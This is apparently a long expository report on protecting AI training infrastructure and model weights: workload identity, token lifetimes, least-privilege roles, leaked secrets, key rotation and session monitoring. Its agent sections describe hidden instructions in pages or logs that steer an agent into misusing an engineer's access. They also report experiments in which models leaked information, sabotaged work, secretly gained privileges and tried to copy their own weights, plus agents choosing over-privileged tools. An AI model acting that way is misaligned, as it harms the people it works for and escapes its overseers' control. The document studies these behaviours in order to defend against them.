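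Kubernetes, which coordinates jobs on a cluster, can distinguish between programs on the same machine because it groups them into pods and gives each pod a service account. Its original tokens never expired and were not tied to a recipient, so any service that received one could impersonate the pod to other services. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019) replaced them with tokens tied to one pod and one recipient. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, these tokens expire after one hour by default and also become invalid when an administrator deletes the pod. However, a service outside the cluster that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a deleted pod's token until it expires.

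The standard token can remain valid for much longer than its stated one hour. Some older programs read their token only once and would fail when it expired, so Kubernetes by default extends the token's real lifetime to a year while still reporting about an hour to the program. Amazon's Kubernetes service sets the limit at 90 days. Someone who steals a token on the first day of a six-week training run may therefore be able to use it on the cluster's control interface until the run ends. Administrators who run their own clusters can turn the extension off, and the audit log records which programs still use stale tokens.

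Federation is useful when a job on one platform needs something on another, such as a dataset in Google Cloud. The job's cluster signs a token that lists the job's attributes in a standard format, OpenID Connect. According to Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation*, the job sends this token to Google's token service, which verifies it and returns a short-lived access token. The cluster never has to store a Google key. The main risk is a rule that accepts too many tokens. For example, GitHub signs tokens for its customers' automated pipelines, so a rule that accepts any valid GitHub token would let in a stranger's pipeline. The rule should name the company's own repository.

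### Certificates from SPIFFE and SPIRE

SPIFFE is an open standard for machine identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. An administrator registers each program with a SPIRE server, specifying the program's identity, the machines it may run on, and properties that distinguish it from other programs.

According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, when a machine starts, its SPIRE agent proves the machine's identity to the server, for example with a document signed by AWS or a private key held in a security chip. The server then sends the agent only the registrations for that machine. A training program presents no credential when it requests an identity from the agent. The agent uses the operating system to identify the calling process and looks up properties such as its user ID and Kubernetes service account. If they match a registration, the agent gives the program a certificate. SecureW2's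 *Workload Identity*, a vendor's guide, gives the certificate's default lifetime as one hour.

A certificate is safer to use with other services than a bearer token. A program must send its whole token to each service it calls, and any of those services could then reuse it. With a certificate, the program sends only proof that it holds the matching private key. Kubernetes (2026) gave this reason for building pod certificates into version 1.37 in August. Kubernetes does not yet include an issuer, so users must install one. The project plans to limit certificates from built-in issuers to 24 hours, but other issuers can make them last up to 91 days, which would give someone who steals the private key a long time to use it.

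Feldman and colleagues also work out what an attacker gains by compromising each part of SPIRE. A compromised program exposes its own identity, and a compromised agent exposes every identity that may run on its machine. An attacker who controls the server can create any identity in the organization's domain. SPIRE servers have no multi-party protection, and the design assumes that their operators are trustworthy. A company worried about insiders should therefore require two-party authorization for server access and registration changes. A registration that matches every program on a machine, or relies on a property the program can set itself, would undo most of the benefit.

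### A six-week training run

Suppose a company trains a model for six weeks, and each checkpoint is two terabytes. The training run can use a separate identity for each of four tasks.

| Task | Narrowest permission | What a stolen token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read training data | Read one version of one dataset | Copying that dataset |
| Save checkpoints | Create new files in this run's folder | Adding a false checkpoint |
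| Restore after a failure | Read this run's latest checkpoint | Copying that checkpoint |
| Report metrics | Add entries to this run's metrics | Falsifying the charts |

Saving and restoring need different identities because only restoring requires permission to read weights. If one identity did both, anyone who stole its token at any point in the six weeks could copy checkpoints. With separate identities, a token that can read weights exists only while the job is starting up. The job should also record a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint somewhere the saving identity cannot write, so that it can reject a forged checkpoint when it restarts.

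A pod has only one service account, so each task runs in its own pod. For example, a pod can copy the latest checkpoint to the training machines and then exit. Forty runs with four tasks each would need 160 separate cloud roles, which few teams would maintain carefully. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* describes how administrators can instead define one role and narrow its permissions for each pod. They also have to block the pods from the server's metadata service. Otherwise, as AWS notes, a pod may be able to obtain credentials other than its own.

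Kubernetes renews the tokens without stopping the run. When a one-hour token reaches 80% of its lifetime, after 48 minutes, Kubernetes requests a new one and writes it to the file the program reads. A pod that lasts the whole six-week run therefore uses about 1,260 tokens. The program must reread the file regularly to pick up each new token, and it has 12 minutes to switch before the old one expires. AWS gives similar advice for programs that keep their own copy of a server role's credentials.

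If the issuer fails for longer than those 12 minutes, the program can no longer save checkpoints to the store. Training can continue, because computation needs no token. A well-designed job therefore writes its checkpoints to local disk and uploads them when the issuer recovers. Longer-lived tokens would let the job keep uploading through longer outages, but they would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token.

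Now suppose 40 runs share one static key with full access to storage, and each run has 50 checkpoints. A thief with the key can copy, alter or delete all 2,000 checkpoints, which hold four petabytes of weights. The key works until someone notices the theft and replaces it in all 40 runs. A stolen metrics token gives no access to weights, and a stolen restore token gives access to one checkpoint for up to an hour.

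An attacker who steals a credential that lasts an hour may still have enough time to copy datasets or weights. Copying two terabytes in an hour takes about 4.4 gigabits per second, which a well-connected server can manage. Short credential lifetimes therefore protect datasets and weights only if the store also rejects requests from outside the training network or limits how fast anyone can copy from it. Separate identities also do little against an attacker who hijacks the training program, because it already holds the weights.

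### How much unnecessary access programs have

The most detailed measurement comes from outside machine learning. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined 789 open-source applications written for AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. Their software read each application's source code to find which cloud services it called and which permissions those calls needed, then compared these with the permissions the developers had granted.

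In the study, 47.7% of the applications had excess permissions. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. In 18.8% of applications, the excess included permissions that could help an attacker gain further privileges.

The averages overstate the excess permissions of a typical application, since more than half of the applications had none. Much of the total came from wildcards, which are rules that grant every action on a service at once. The count also gives every permission equal weight, though one unnecessary permission to read a checkpoint store is worse than hundreds for services a company doesn't use.

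The comparison between shared and separate policies is more relevant to training jobs. The over-privilege ratio was 3.60 where each function had its own policy and 95.94 where all of an application's functions shared one. In one application, five functions shared six database permissions although each needed only one, so a function that listed tasks could also delete them. Developers who write separate policies are probably more careful in general, which may explain part of the difference. But a shared identity needs every permission that any workload using it needs, and this applies to training jobs as much as to small web applications.

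*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. The second figure probably overstates the problem, because a program may need a permission that it rarely uses. AWS offers a tool that drafts a policy from the permissions a role used during a chosen period. If an engineer chose a week in which a training job had no hardware failures, the draft would leave out the permission to restore a checkpoint, and the job would fail at its next restart.

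### Releasing keys only to approved hardware

A cloud provider's document can prove which machine is making a request, but not whether someone has tampered with the software on it. Hardware attestation is meant to detect such tampering. As the machine starts, a security processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. When the machine needs the key to a model's weights, the key service sends it a random number, and the processor signs that number together with the fingerprints. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old signed response.

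The key service verifies the signature using the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, it encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that machine's protected area can read it. A thief who copies the encrypted weights and steals an administrator's password still can't obtain the key on their own server, unless the password also lets them change the approved list.

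Attestation proves which software started, but that software may have flaws. If an approved program has a debugging function that prints the weights, the key service will still release the key to it. Companies also have to remove versions from the approved list when they discover flaws in them, or an attacker can start one and pass the check. Attestation also depends on the chip manufacturer.

The method suits servers that run a finished model, because their software changes rarely and a second person can review each new version. It is much harder to use in research, where engineers change the training code many times a day. A company could approve a general environment that runs any researcher's code, but it would then learn little from the attestation about what that code does with the weights.

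### IBM's tests with stolen credentials

IBM's X-Force Red, a team that simulates attacks for clients, has tested what attackers can reach on machine learning platforms with stolen credentials. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson, January 2025) covered Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* later extended the work to training environments, including Amazon's SageMaker and the open-source tool MLflow.

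| Stolen credential | What it reached |
|---|---|
| A data scientist's Azure access token | Models in Azure Machine Learning, and later the server running a model |
| A BigML API key | Private datasets |
| An engineer's Google Cloud access token | Models in Vertex AI |
| MLflow credentials stored in a notebook | Models in the MLflow registry |
| A personal access token for a source-code system | Training code, then a training server and the credentials on it |
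| AWS keys with full SageMaker access | A SageMaker notebook server |
| AWS keys with read-only access to SageMaker and storage | Trained models |
| AWS keys that could also write to storage | Model files, then the server that loaded them |

Read-only access is enough to steal model weights, although it is relatively harmless in many business systems. With write access to storage, an attacker could replace a model and take over the server that loaded it, because some model file formats can contain code that runs on loading. The storage permissions therefore mattered as much as the registry's rules.

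Several of these attacks depended on credentials left in a notebook, a file share or a server's settings. Roles, federation or SPIFFE would have removed some of those credentials, but would not have protected the data scientist's own Azure token. Hawkins recommends separate accounts for machine learning systems, controlled through privileged access management, and expiry dates on personal access tokens.

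The tests show what an attacker can do after stealing a credential, not how often thefts happen or succeed. Hawkins writes that he and his colleagues have used the later attacks in work for clients, but he gives no success rate. IBM also sells such tests. The results are still directly relevant to AI developers because they concern the kinds of notebooks, registries and training servers that developers use.

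### AI agents and borrowed credentials

An AI agent combines a language model with tools and credentials, and chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Many agents run with a person's access. If an engineer starts a coding agent in her terminal, it can usually do whatever her account can do at that moment. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page or log file that the agent reads may be able to misuse her access without stealing any credential.

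Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why the error rate jumped in one training run. If the agent uses her session, the audit log records its actions under her name, so investigators can't tell which actions were hers. A dishonest engineer could then blame the agent for a theft. If the agent has its own identity, the log separates its actions from hers but may not record who gave the instruction. A separate identity can also give the agent too much access, as with coding assistants that reveal restricted material to their users.

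The better arrangement is delegation, with a token that names both the engineer and the agent and permits only what both are allowed to do. Companies often do this with OAuth, a standard that lets users grant a program limited access without revealing their passwords. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth's permissions, called scopes, are the wrong kind of limit for agents because they restrict the type of operation, such as reading files, but not which files a task requires. In the example, permission to read storage would cover the logs of the failing run and also every checkpoint the engineer can open. The paper proposes deriving permissions from the wording of the task.

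*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is hard because the wording may be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt can request more access than the user intended. It recommends limits at several levels. For the failing run, the company could show the agent only the tools for reading logs and metrics, check that each step needs the tool it calls, accept only that run's name as input, and return a few hundred lines at a time. If the agent starts a second agent to draw a chart, the second should get access only to the metrics.

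Companies can't rely on the model to choose the least powerful tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models made this mistake more often after a temporary failure. This is worrying for long tasks on a cluster, where temporary failures are routine. Tool developers can already attach hints about what a tool does, but the second paper found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use these hints.

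*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes a more optimistic case for limits outside the model. Companies settled for broad roles because nobody could work out new permissions for an employee before every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can compute the permissions when someone assigns the task. The paper concludes that this is feasible and argues that it will still work as agents become more capable, because an agent can't misuse a credential it never received.

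That argument holds only if the agent can't find another credential. Hawkins found working credentials in notebooks and server settings, where coding agents work. Tight permissions can also block legitimate work, because it may not be clear at the start which logs an agent will need to investigate an unexplained fault. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends that researchers measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as the share of attacks prevented.

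### Deployed models as insider risks

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose that the US government treat AI models as possible insiders too. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI models, and the fourth works at the AI Policy Network.

AI models arguably meet official definitions of insider risk, which require authorized access and harmful actions but not malicious intent. Models now have authorized access, including on classified US military networks. In experiments, they have taken actions that would count as insider harm, such as leaking information, sabotaging work, secretly gaining privileges and trying to copy their own weights. Yet most insider risk programs don't cover models because they define an insider as a person.

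Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if testing and monitoring fail. They also want clear rules about which behavior should cause a model to lose access. They acknowledge that misbehavior in adversarial experiments does not show that a model will behave the same way in ordinary use. Their memo is a policy argument, and they did not test whether these measures work.

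The case applies at least as strongly to AI developers, whose agents may work on the training code and on systems close to the weights. But the claim that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people is overstated. A company can test a model thousands of times before granting it access, record everything it does, and revoke its credentials within seconds, and it can't do any of these to the same degree with an employee. However, the threat of prison may not deter a model as it can an employee.

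Two-party authorization is also weaker when one copy of a model requests access to a checkpoint and another copy approves it, because the same flaw or hidden instruction can affect both. Agent requests that would expose weights should therefore go to a human approver, and the agent should have no access to that person's credentials.

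## Leaked secrets and credential rotation

Short-lived machine tokens replace many stored keys, but not all. Data suppliers, model hubs and other outside services still issue static API keys, and a company's own token issuer needs a signing key that may last for months or years. The company has to store these secrets, and copies often end up where other people can read them.

### Where machine learning work leaks secrets

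Suppose an engineer trying a new dataset pastes the supplier's key into a notebook, a document that mixes code with its output, and prints her settings to find a bug. The key is now in both the code and the output. She commits the notebook to a code repository, notices the mistake the next day and deletes the key. But the repository keeps every past version of the file, so anyone with a copy of the repository can still read the key.

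Container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, have the same weakness. Developers build them in layers, and anyone who downloads an image can recover a file from the layer that added it, even if a later layer deletes it.

Training datasets can contain leaked credentials. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of API credentials exposed on the web, cites a Truffle Security scan that found about 12,000 working keys and passwords in web data of the kind that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trains on. Most of those keys belong to outsiders, but a company that trains a coding model on its own repositories may include its own keys in the training data, and the model may later repeat them.

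Leaked secrets have been measured longest in public code on GitHub. In 2019, Meli, McNiece and Reaves found them in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new secrets appearing every day. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew faster, by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%, to roughly 1.5 per hundred commits.

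GitGuardian sells secret detection, and its count of secrets depends on what its software recognizes. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that such figures also depend on how the vendor treats duplicates, and that a detected secret may not have worked.

Keys for AI services made up 1.28 million of the 2025 total, an increase of 81%. Commits that developers wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, about twice the overall rate. GitGuardian advises against blaming the tool alone, since a developer still decides what to accept. The higher rate may also reflect differences between projects, because code that connects several new AI services has more keys to leak. GitGuardian found another 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, and 2,117 of them still worked.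 Popular setup guides often tell users to put the key directly in the file.

In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured leaks in 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, where developers publish a model together with a web page for trying it. A scanner found 3,418 different tokens written into the files of 4,846 applications, or about one application in 200. The most common were RSA private keys (662), keys for Alibaba's cloud (145) and keys for Hugging Face (125). Most of the tokens were in source code on Hugging Face, even though the platform scans that code for secrets. Container images exposed 357 tokens on Hugging Face and 393 on Replicate.

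Many of these applications are hobby projects, so the rate of one in 200 is weak evidence about the private repositories of a leading AI developer. How the tokens spread is more relevant. For example, an official Replicate application had the Hugging Face token of Replicate's own team account in its container image, and the same token then appeared in the images of 76 other applications. A large AI developer's teams also build on shared base images, so a secret left in one of them could spread through the whole company.

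Secrets can leak even when developers follow the official advice. Hugging Face tells developers to enter secrets on a settings page, and the platform passes the values to the program when it starts. Gu and colleagues identified 936 applications that did this but appeared to write the secret to their logs, which anyone could read. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, which suggests about 176 among all 936. Some of the cases they rejected as false alarms logged only the first few characters of a key. Others logged the whole key, but only when a call to the service failed, and those seem like leaks too.

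Private systems probably contain more secrets than public ones. GitGuardian found that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. It also found that 28% of incidents began entirely outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys during urgent repairs. GitGuardian also analyzed data from the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, which spread through software packages and stole credentials from the machines it reached. The 6,943 compromised machines held 33,185 unique secrets, and each secret appeared about nine times on average. An engineer who deletes one copy of a key has therefore probably missed several others, but revoking the key makes every copy useless.

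### What secret scanners find and miss

A secret scanner searches text for patterns. Many providers begin their keys with fixed characters, such as "hf_" for Hugging Face, so a rule can look for those characters followed by a string of the right length. For secrets without a fixed format, scanners look for random-looking strings, especially next to names such as "api_key". Some scanners then test the key with its provider. A company can scan an engineer's changes on her laptop and again when she uploads them, and can also scan old code, images and logs. Blocking the upload is much better than finding the key afterwards, because nobody else has seen the key yet.

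Researchers judge scanners by precision, the share of alerts that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that the scanner finds. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine scanners. GitHub's had the highest precision, at 75%, but a recall of only 6%. Gitleaks, a popular open-source scanner, came second with a precision of 46%. Five of the nine had a precision below 7%, or more than 14 alerts for each real secret, and engineers who receive that many false alarms soon stop reading the alerts.

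Scanners did little better when *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested them on 194 credentials in live web applications. Titus had a precision of 78.4% but found only 40 of the credentials. JSluice found 62, but most of its alerts were false, partly because it mistook form field identifiers for keys. SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms. SecretSifter, which also examines the application while it runs, did better than the others on precision and recall combined.

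A scanner can miss a key because of the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) changed only the character after a key, and Gitleaks missed the key for eight of the 16 characters tested, all of which are common in real code. TruffleHog, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, found all of the AWS keys when the matching secret was in the same file, but none when the key was alone. Requiring both avoids false alarms, but a thief can still combine a key and a secret found in different files.

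Some newer secret detectors use machine learning, and their published scores may be too high. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found duplicated examples in SecretBench, a standard dataset for training and testing these detectors. A model can memorize a duplicate from training instead of recognizing a new secret, which raised some models' scores by up to 26%.

A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a repository has no secrets. Scanning is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and catches some mistakes early, but a company should assume that some of its keys will leak unnoticed.

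### Vaults and credentials created on demand

With a secrets manager, often called a vault, the code contains only the secret's name. When the program starts, it uses its machine identity to fetch the current value from the vault, which records the request. An engineer can replace the secret once in the vault instead of searching for it in dozens of files.

A vault can also create credentials on demand. Suppose an evaluation job needs to read a database of test results. The vault uses an administrator's credential for that database to create a new account with a random password and permission to read one table. An hour later, the vault deletes the account. Because no two jobs share a password, the security team can trace a leaked one to its job and revoke it without stopping the others. This works only with services that let software create and delete accounts. If a data supplier issues one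 key per customer by hand, the vault can only store it.

A vault cannot control what a program does with a secret after receiving it. The applications that printed their secrets to public logs had obtained them from the platform's protected settings. Vaults also collect secrets in one place, which makes them attractive targets. On June 1, 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets of its hosted applications and advised affected users to replace them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that the disclosure does not establish that the attackers copied or used every secret. But users could not easily rule out that the attackers had taken theirs, so replacing them was the safe response.

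The same paper evaluates a vault that sits between an AI agent and the services it calls. In such a design, separate software adds the key to the agent's request, so the key never enters the text that the model reads. Hidden instructions therefore can't make the model reveal the key, though they may still lead the agent to misuse the service.

### Replacing a key that is in use

Rotation replaces a credential with a new one and invalidates the old one. An engineer might have to replace the static storage key from the earlier example without stopping the 40 training runs that share it.

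She first issues a second key and leaves the old one active. She then distributes the new key through the vault. Programs that regularly reread the vault switch to it on their own, but a program that read the key once at startup needs a restart, which for a training job means waiting for the next checkpoint. The store's log records which key each request used, so she can watch use of the old key decline and find programs she had forgotten about. Once nothing uses the old key, she revokes it. Disabling it before deleting it is safer, because she can turn it back on if something breaks. Finally, she tries the old key herself to check that the store refuses it.

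The hard part of rotating a key is determining when nothing uses the old one. A week without traffic proves little if a monthly evaluation still uses the key. Revoking it after that week can break the evaluation three weeks later, when people may have forgotten the change.

Signing keys need a different order because other systems must recognize the new key before anyone signs with it. The company publishes the new public key, waits until every service that checks tokens has loaded it, and then starts signing with the new private key. It withdraws the old public key after the last token signed with the old private key has expired. Some services may have saved copies of the old public key, and they will keep accepting tokens signed with the old private key until someone clears those copies.

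All this describes scheduled rotation, which a company can plan around its work. After a leak, it needs emergency rotation, and the period in which both keys work also gives the thief more time. The company may have to revoke the old key at once and accept that 40 runs can't save checkpoints to the store until they receive the new one. It must also look for accounts or keys that the thief created in the meantime, because revoking the stolen key does not remove them.

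Credentials that expire automatically, such as short-lived machine tokens, stop working even if nobody revokes them. This helps because revocation is the step people are most tempted to postpone.

Scheduled rotation is valuable partly as practice for an emergency. If nobody has ever replaced the storage key, managers will want proof of a leak before they stop 40 expensive training runs. A company that replaces the key every quarter knows which programs break and how long they take to fix.

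### Can a key expire before a thief uses it?

Suppose a credential lasts for a time *T*, leaks at a random moment during that time, and a thief first uses it after a delay *a* that is shorter than *T*. When the leak happens, the remaining life of the credential is equally likely to be anything between zero and *T*. The credential expires before the thief uses it only if the remaining life is less than *a*, so the probability is:

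*a* / *T*

If a credential leaks at a random point in its lifetime and the thief takes 20 minutes to use it, a 90-day key (129,600 minutes) expires before the thief can use it in 0.015% of cases, and a one-hour token does in 33%.

Researchers have measured how quickly attackers use leaked credentials by planting working AWS keys in public and waiting for someone to use them. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac, 2024) lists such experiments going back to 2020. In Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, attackers took one minute to find and abuse a key that gave full access to a cloud server account. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports a test by the security company Cybenari in which the first use came after 127 seconds. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran its own experiment and explains that attackers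 can act this quickly because GitHub lets anyone list new public repositories as they appear.

In *We leaked 75 AWS keys to see who watches private repos turn public* (2026), researchers put live keys in private repositories and then made the repositories public. The first use came after six minutes, and most first visits came after about eight. The table applies the formula to these delays and some longer ones.

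| Delay before first use | 90-day key expires first | 24-hour key expires first | One-hour token expires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.0008% | 0.07% | 1.7% |
| 127 seconds | 0.0016% | 0.15% | 3.5% |
| 8 minutes | 0.006% | 0.56% | 13% |
| 20 minutes | 0.015% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 3 days | 3.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing a key every 90 days is almost useless against someone who watches public code for leaks, and replacing it every 30 days would only triple the negligible chance that it expires before he uses it. Even a one-hour token is usually still valid when the thief acts, but it greatly reduces how long he can use it. If he acts *a* = 20 minutes after the leak and the credential is still valid, he has on average (*T* − *a*)/2 left, where *T* is the credential's lifetime. That is about 45 days for the 90-day key and 20 minutes for the one-hour token.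 At the speed needed to copy a two-terabyte checkpoint in an hour, he could copy about a third of it in 20 minutes.

The formula overstates the benefit of expiry if keys tend to leak when they are new. An engineer is most likely to paste a key into a notebook on the day she receives it, when nearly all of its lifetime remains. Expiry also fails if the thief controls the machine that receives the replacements, since he gets each new credential too.

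The experiments are also limited because nearly all of them used AWS keys on public code sites, which attackers search constantly. When a researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center planted keys on GitHub, someone tested them within minutes, but keys he had left elsewhere went untested for days. A checkpoint-store token in an old container image might also go unnoticed for weeks, so expiry is much more likely to disable it before an attacker uses it.

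Many of the first outsiders to try the planted keys may also have been harmless. Outsiders used the 75 keys 139 times, mostly just to check that they still worked. Only one host, which made five of those uses, explored the account behind a key. In the SANS test, almost all the attempts came from one company. The measured times therefore show how quickly someone notices a key, and real abuse may come later. Companies can also plant keys inside their own networks as alarms.

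The most promising defense against attackers who exploit leaked keys quickly is to revoke the keys automatically. In the 75-key experiment, GitHub alerted AWS, which locked the keys. Google Cloud also disables leaked service account keys automatically. Automatic revocation works only when a scanner recognizes the key and the key's provider participates, so an AI developer would have to build an equivalent system for tokens it issues itself.

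### Keys that still work years after a leak

Many companies never revoke leaked keys. In January 2025, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and nearly 70% still worked. A year later, the figure was still above 64%. At that pace, owners would take about eight years to revoke half of the remaining keys.

Most of these keys stayed usable for more than three years after a scanner found them, so detection alone is not enough. The sample comes from public GitHub, though, and some of the keys probably belong to abandoned personal projects that no attacker wants.

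One reason may be that people mistake hiding a key for revoking it. In the 75-key experiment, outsiders continued to use the keys after the researchers made the repositories private again. Sometimes nobody knows who owns a key or which programs depend on it, and revoking it could cause an outage. The person who finds the key can see that risk much more easily than the risk of leaving the key active. Recording the owner and dependent programs when issuing a key makes this decision easier.

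Security teams also tend to deal first with keys that a scanner has confirmed as working. GitGuardian found that this approach misses 46% of critical secrets, because software can't automatically test every type. An outside scanner can't check, for example, whether an internal server still accepts a private key. A company can often test such keys itself, and it should treat those it can't test as live.

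### Why regular password changes fell out of favor

For decades, companies made employees change their passwords every few months, but research on this practice has been discouraging. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied passwords at the University of North Carolina, which required a new one every three months. They obtained the hashed (scrambled) passwords of 10,374 closed accounts, with four to 15 successive passwords for each. They cracked as many passwords as they could and kept the 7,752 accounts where they had recovered at least one that the owner later replaced.

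The researchers then tested whether someone who knew an old password could guess a later one. Their program made small changes to the old password, such as raising a final digit or replacing "a" with "@", alone or in combination. It learned from four-fifths of the accounts which changes worked best, then tried them on the rest, starting with the most successful.

The program found 41% of the later passwords in an average of under three seconds each when it could test guesses freely, as an attacker with a stolen password file or an encrypted document can. It found 17% with an average of fewer than five guesses, few enough that many login pages would allow them. Among accounts whose owners had made such changes before, the 41% figure rose to 63%.

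The sample excludes people whose passwords were not cracked, and they probably also chose their replacements more carefully. But even if the program had failed on every excluded account, it would still have found about 31% of the later passwords. The passwords also date from 2004 to 2009, before password managers that generate random passwords became common.

Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) concluded that password expiry has a minor benefit at best, even if people choose each new password independently. Suppose an attacker can try every possible password once in a year. If the password never changes, he is certain to find it. If it changes every quarter, he can try a quarter of the possibilities against each password, and his chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Ever more frequent changes lower this only to about 63%. If he can try just 1% of the possibilities in a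 year, his chance is about 1% with or without quarterly changes.

In an earlier guideline, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised organizations not to require periodic password changes. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and often make small changes to the old one, which creates a false sense of security. The current version, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, prohibits organizations from requiring periodic changes, but requires them to force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

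None of this is a reason to stop rotating machine keys. NIST defines a password as a secret that a person is meant to choose and then memorize or write down. Software generates a machine key at random, so Zhang and colleagues' program could not use the old key to guess the new one. Generated keys also don't get weaker with repeated changes, as passwords can when people tire of changing them.

Machine keys need rotating because somebody may have stolen one without the company noticing. The argument about guessing doesn't apply to them either, because nobody can search through all the possible values of a long random key. NIST's rule about compromised passwords makes just as much sense for machine keys.

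### Microsoft's forgotten signing key

In 2023, attackers used a seven-year-old Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the most detailed public account of what can happen when a company stops rotating a key. The board was a US government panel that investigated major security incidents, and Microsoft cooperated fully with its review.

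Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Its business login system later began replacing signing keys automatically, but employees still replaced keys in the older consumer system by hand, and did so infrequently. After manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys entirely. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this because it had difficulty strengthening the system. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of their active keys.

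A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, obtained the key. The group could then sign its own tokens, which Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine, so it never had to steal a password or pass MFA. A consumer key should not have worked for business accounts, but Microsoft had begun to list consumer and business keys in one place without adequately updating the software that told them apart. This flaw gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations.

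In May and June 2023, the group read the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed unusual access on June 15 and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft at first suspected ordinary stolen credentials or compromised devices, and realized only on June 26 that someone was forging tokens.

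Microsoft had to do more than delete the key to revoke it. Between June 24 and July 3, it stopped the key from signing valid tokens and cleared saved data in other systems that might still have accepted tokens signed with it. It blocked the type of request the attackers had used and updated software across its services to fix the flaw. It also replaced other consumer and business signing keys with new ones issued from infrastructure it considered safer, and improved its monitoring of the login systems.

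Revoking the key appears to have worked, because the attackers almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. It also helped Microsoft work out the extent of the intrusion. No legitimate system was signing with the key any longer, so every new attempt to use it came from the attackers.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it, or set up alerts for old keys. This seems right, but rotation might not have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses and still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key. If the group took it during a 2021 intrusion into Microsoft's network, as Microsoft suspects without direct evidence, replacing it afterwards would have locked them out. But if they still had a way to steal keys in 2023, they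 could have taken the replacement too.

This was a single incident at an email provider, but an AI developer that runs its own SPIRE server has a similar signing key to protect. An attacker who stole that key could sign a certificate for an identity with permission to read checkpoints. Short certificate lifetimes would not stop the attacker, who could keep signing new ones.

Microsoft stopped rotating keys in 2021 after the procedure took down a major service. That was understandable, and an AI developer with thousands of chips in use would be tempted to do the same. Microsoft's worse mistake was to leave rotation off for two years without a replacement or even an alert about the age of its keys.

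## Session monitoring and insider detection

Session monitoring means watching or recording what an identity does after it has signed in, to detect unusual activity. It can catch insiders as well as outsiders with stolen credentials. The State Department caught the 2023 Microsoft intrusion by noticing unusual access to its mailboxes, after the attackers' forged tokens had passed as genuine.

### What a monitored session records

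When the engineer from the earlier example compares one layer of a protected checkpoint, all the traffic between her and the checkpoint store passes through the broker. The broker can record that traffic and attach her name, her approved request and the incident ticket. When administrators need a command line, companies often use, instead of a broker, a bastion host, which is a locked-down machine that is the only way into the protected network.

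A company can observe her work at several points.

| Point of observation | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commands at the broker | Each command and the text it returns | What a script does after she starts it |
| Queries at the broker or store | The file or table, and how much she read | What she does with the result |
| Screen recording | What she saw and clicked | Programs running in the background |
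| Sensor on the host machine | Programs that start, files they open, connections they make | What a program computes in memory |
| Cloud control-plane events | New roles, new export jobs, changed key permissions | Reads of individual files, which often need separate logging |

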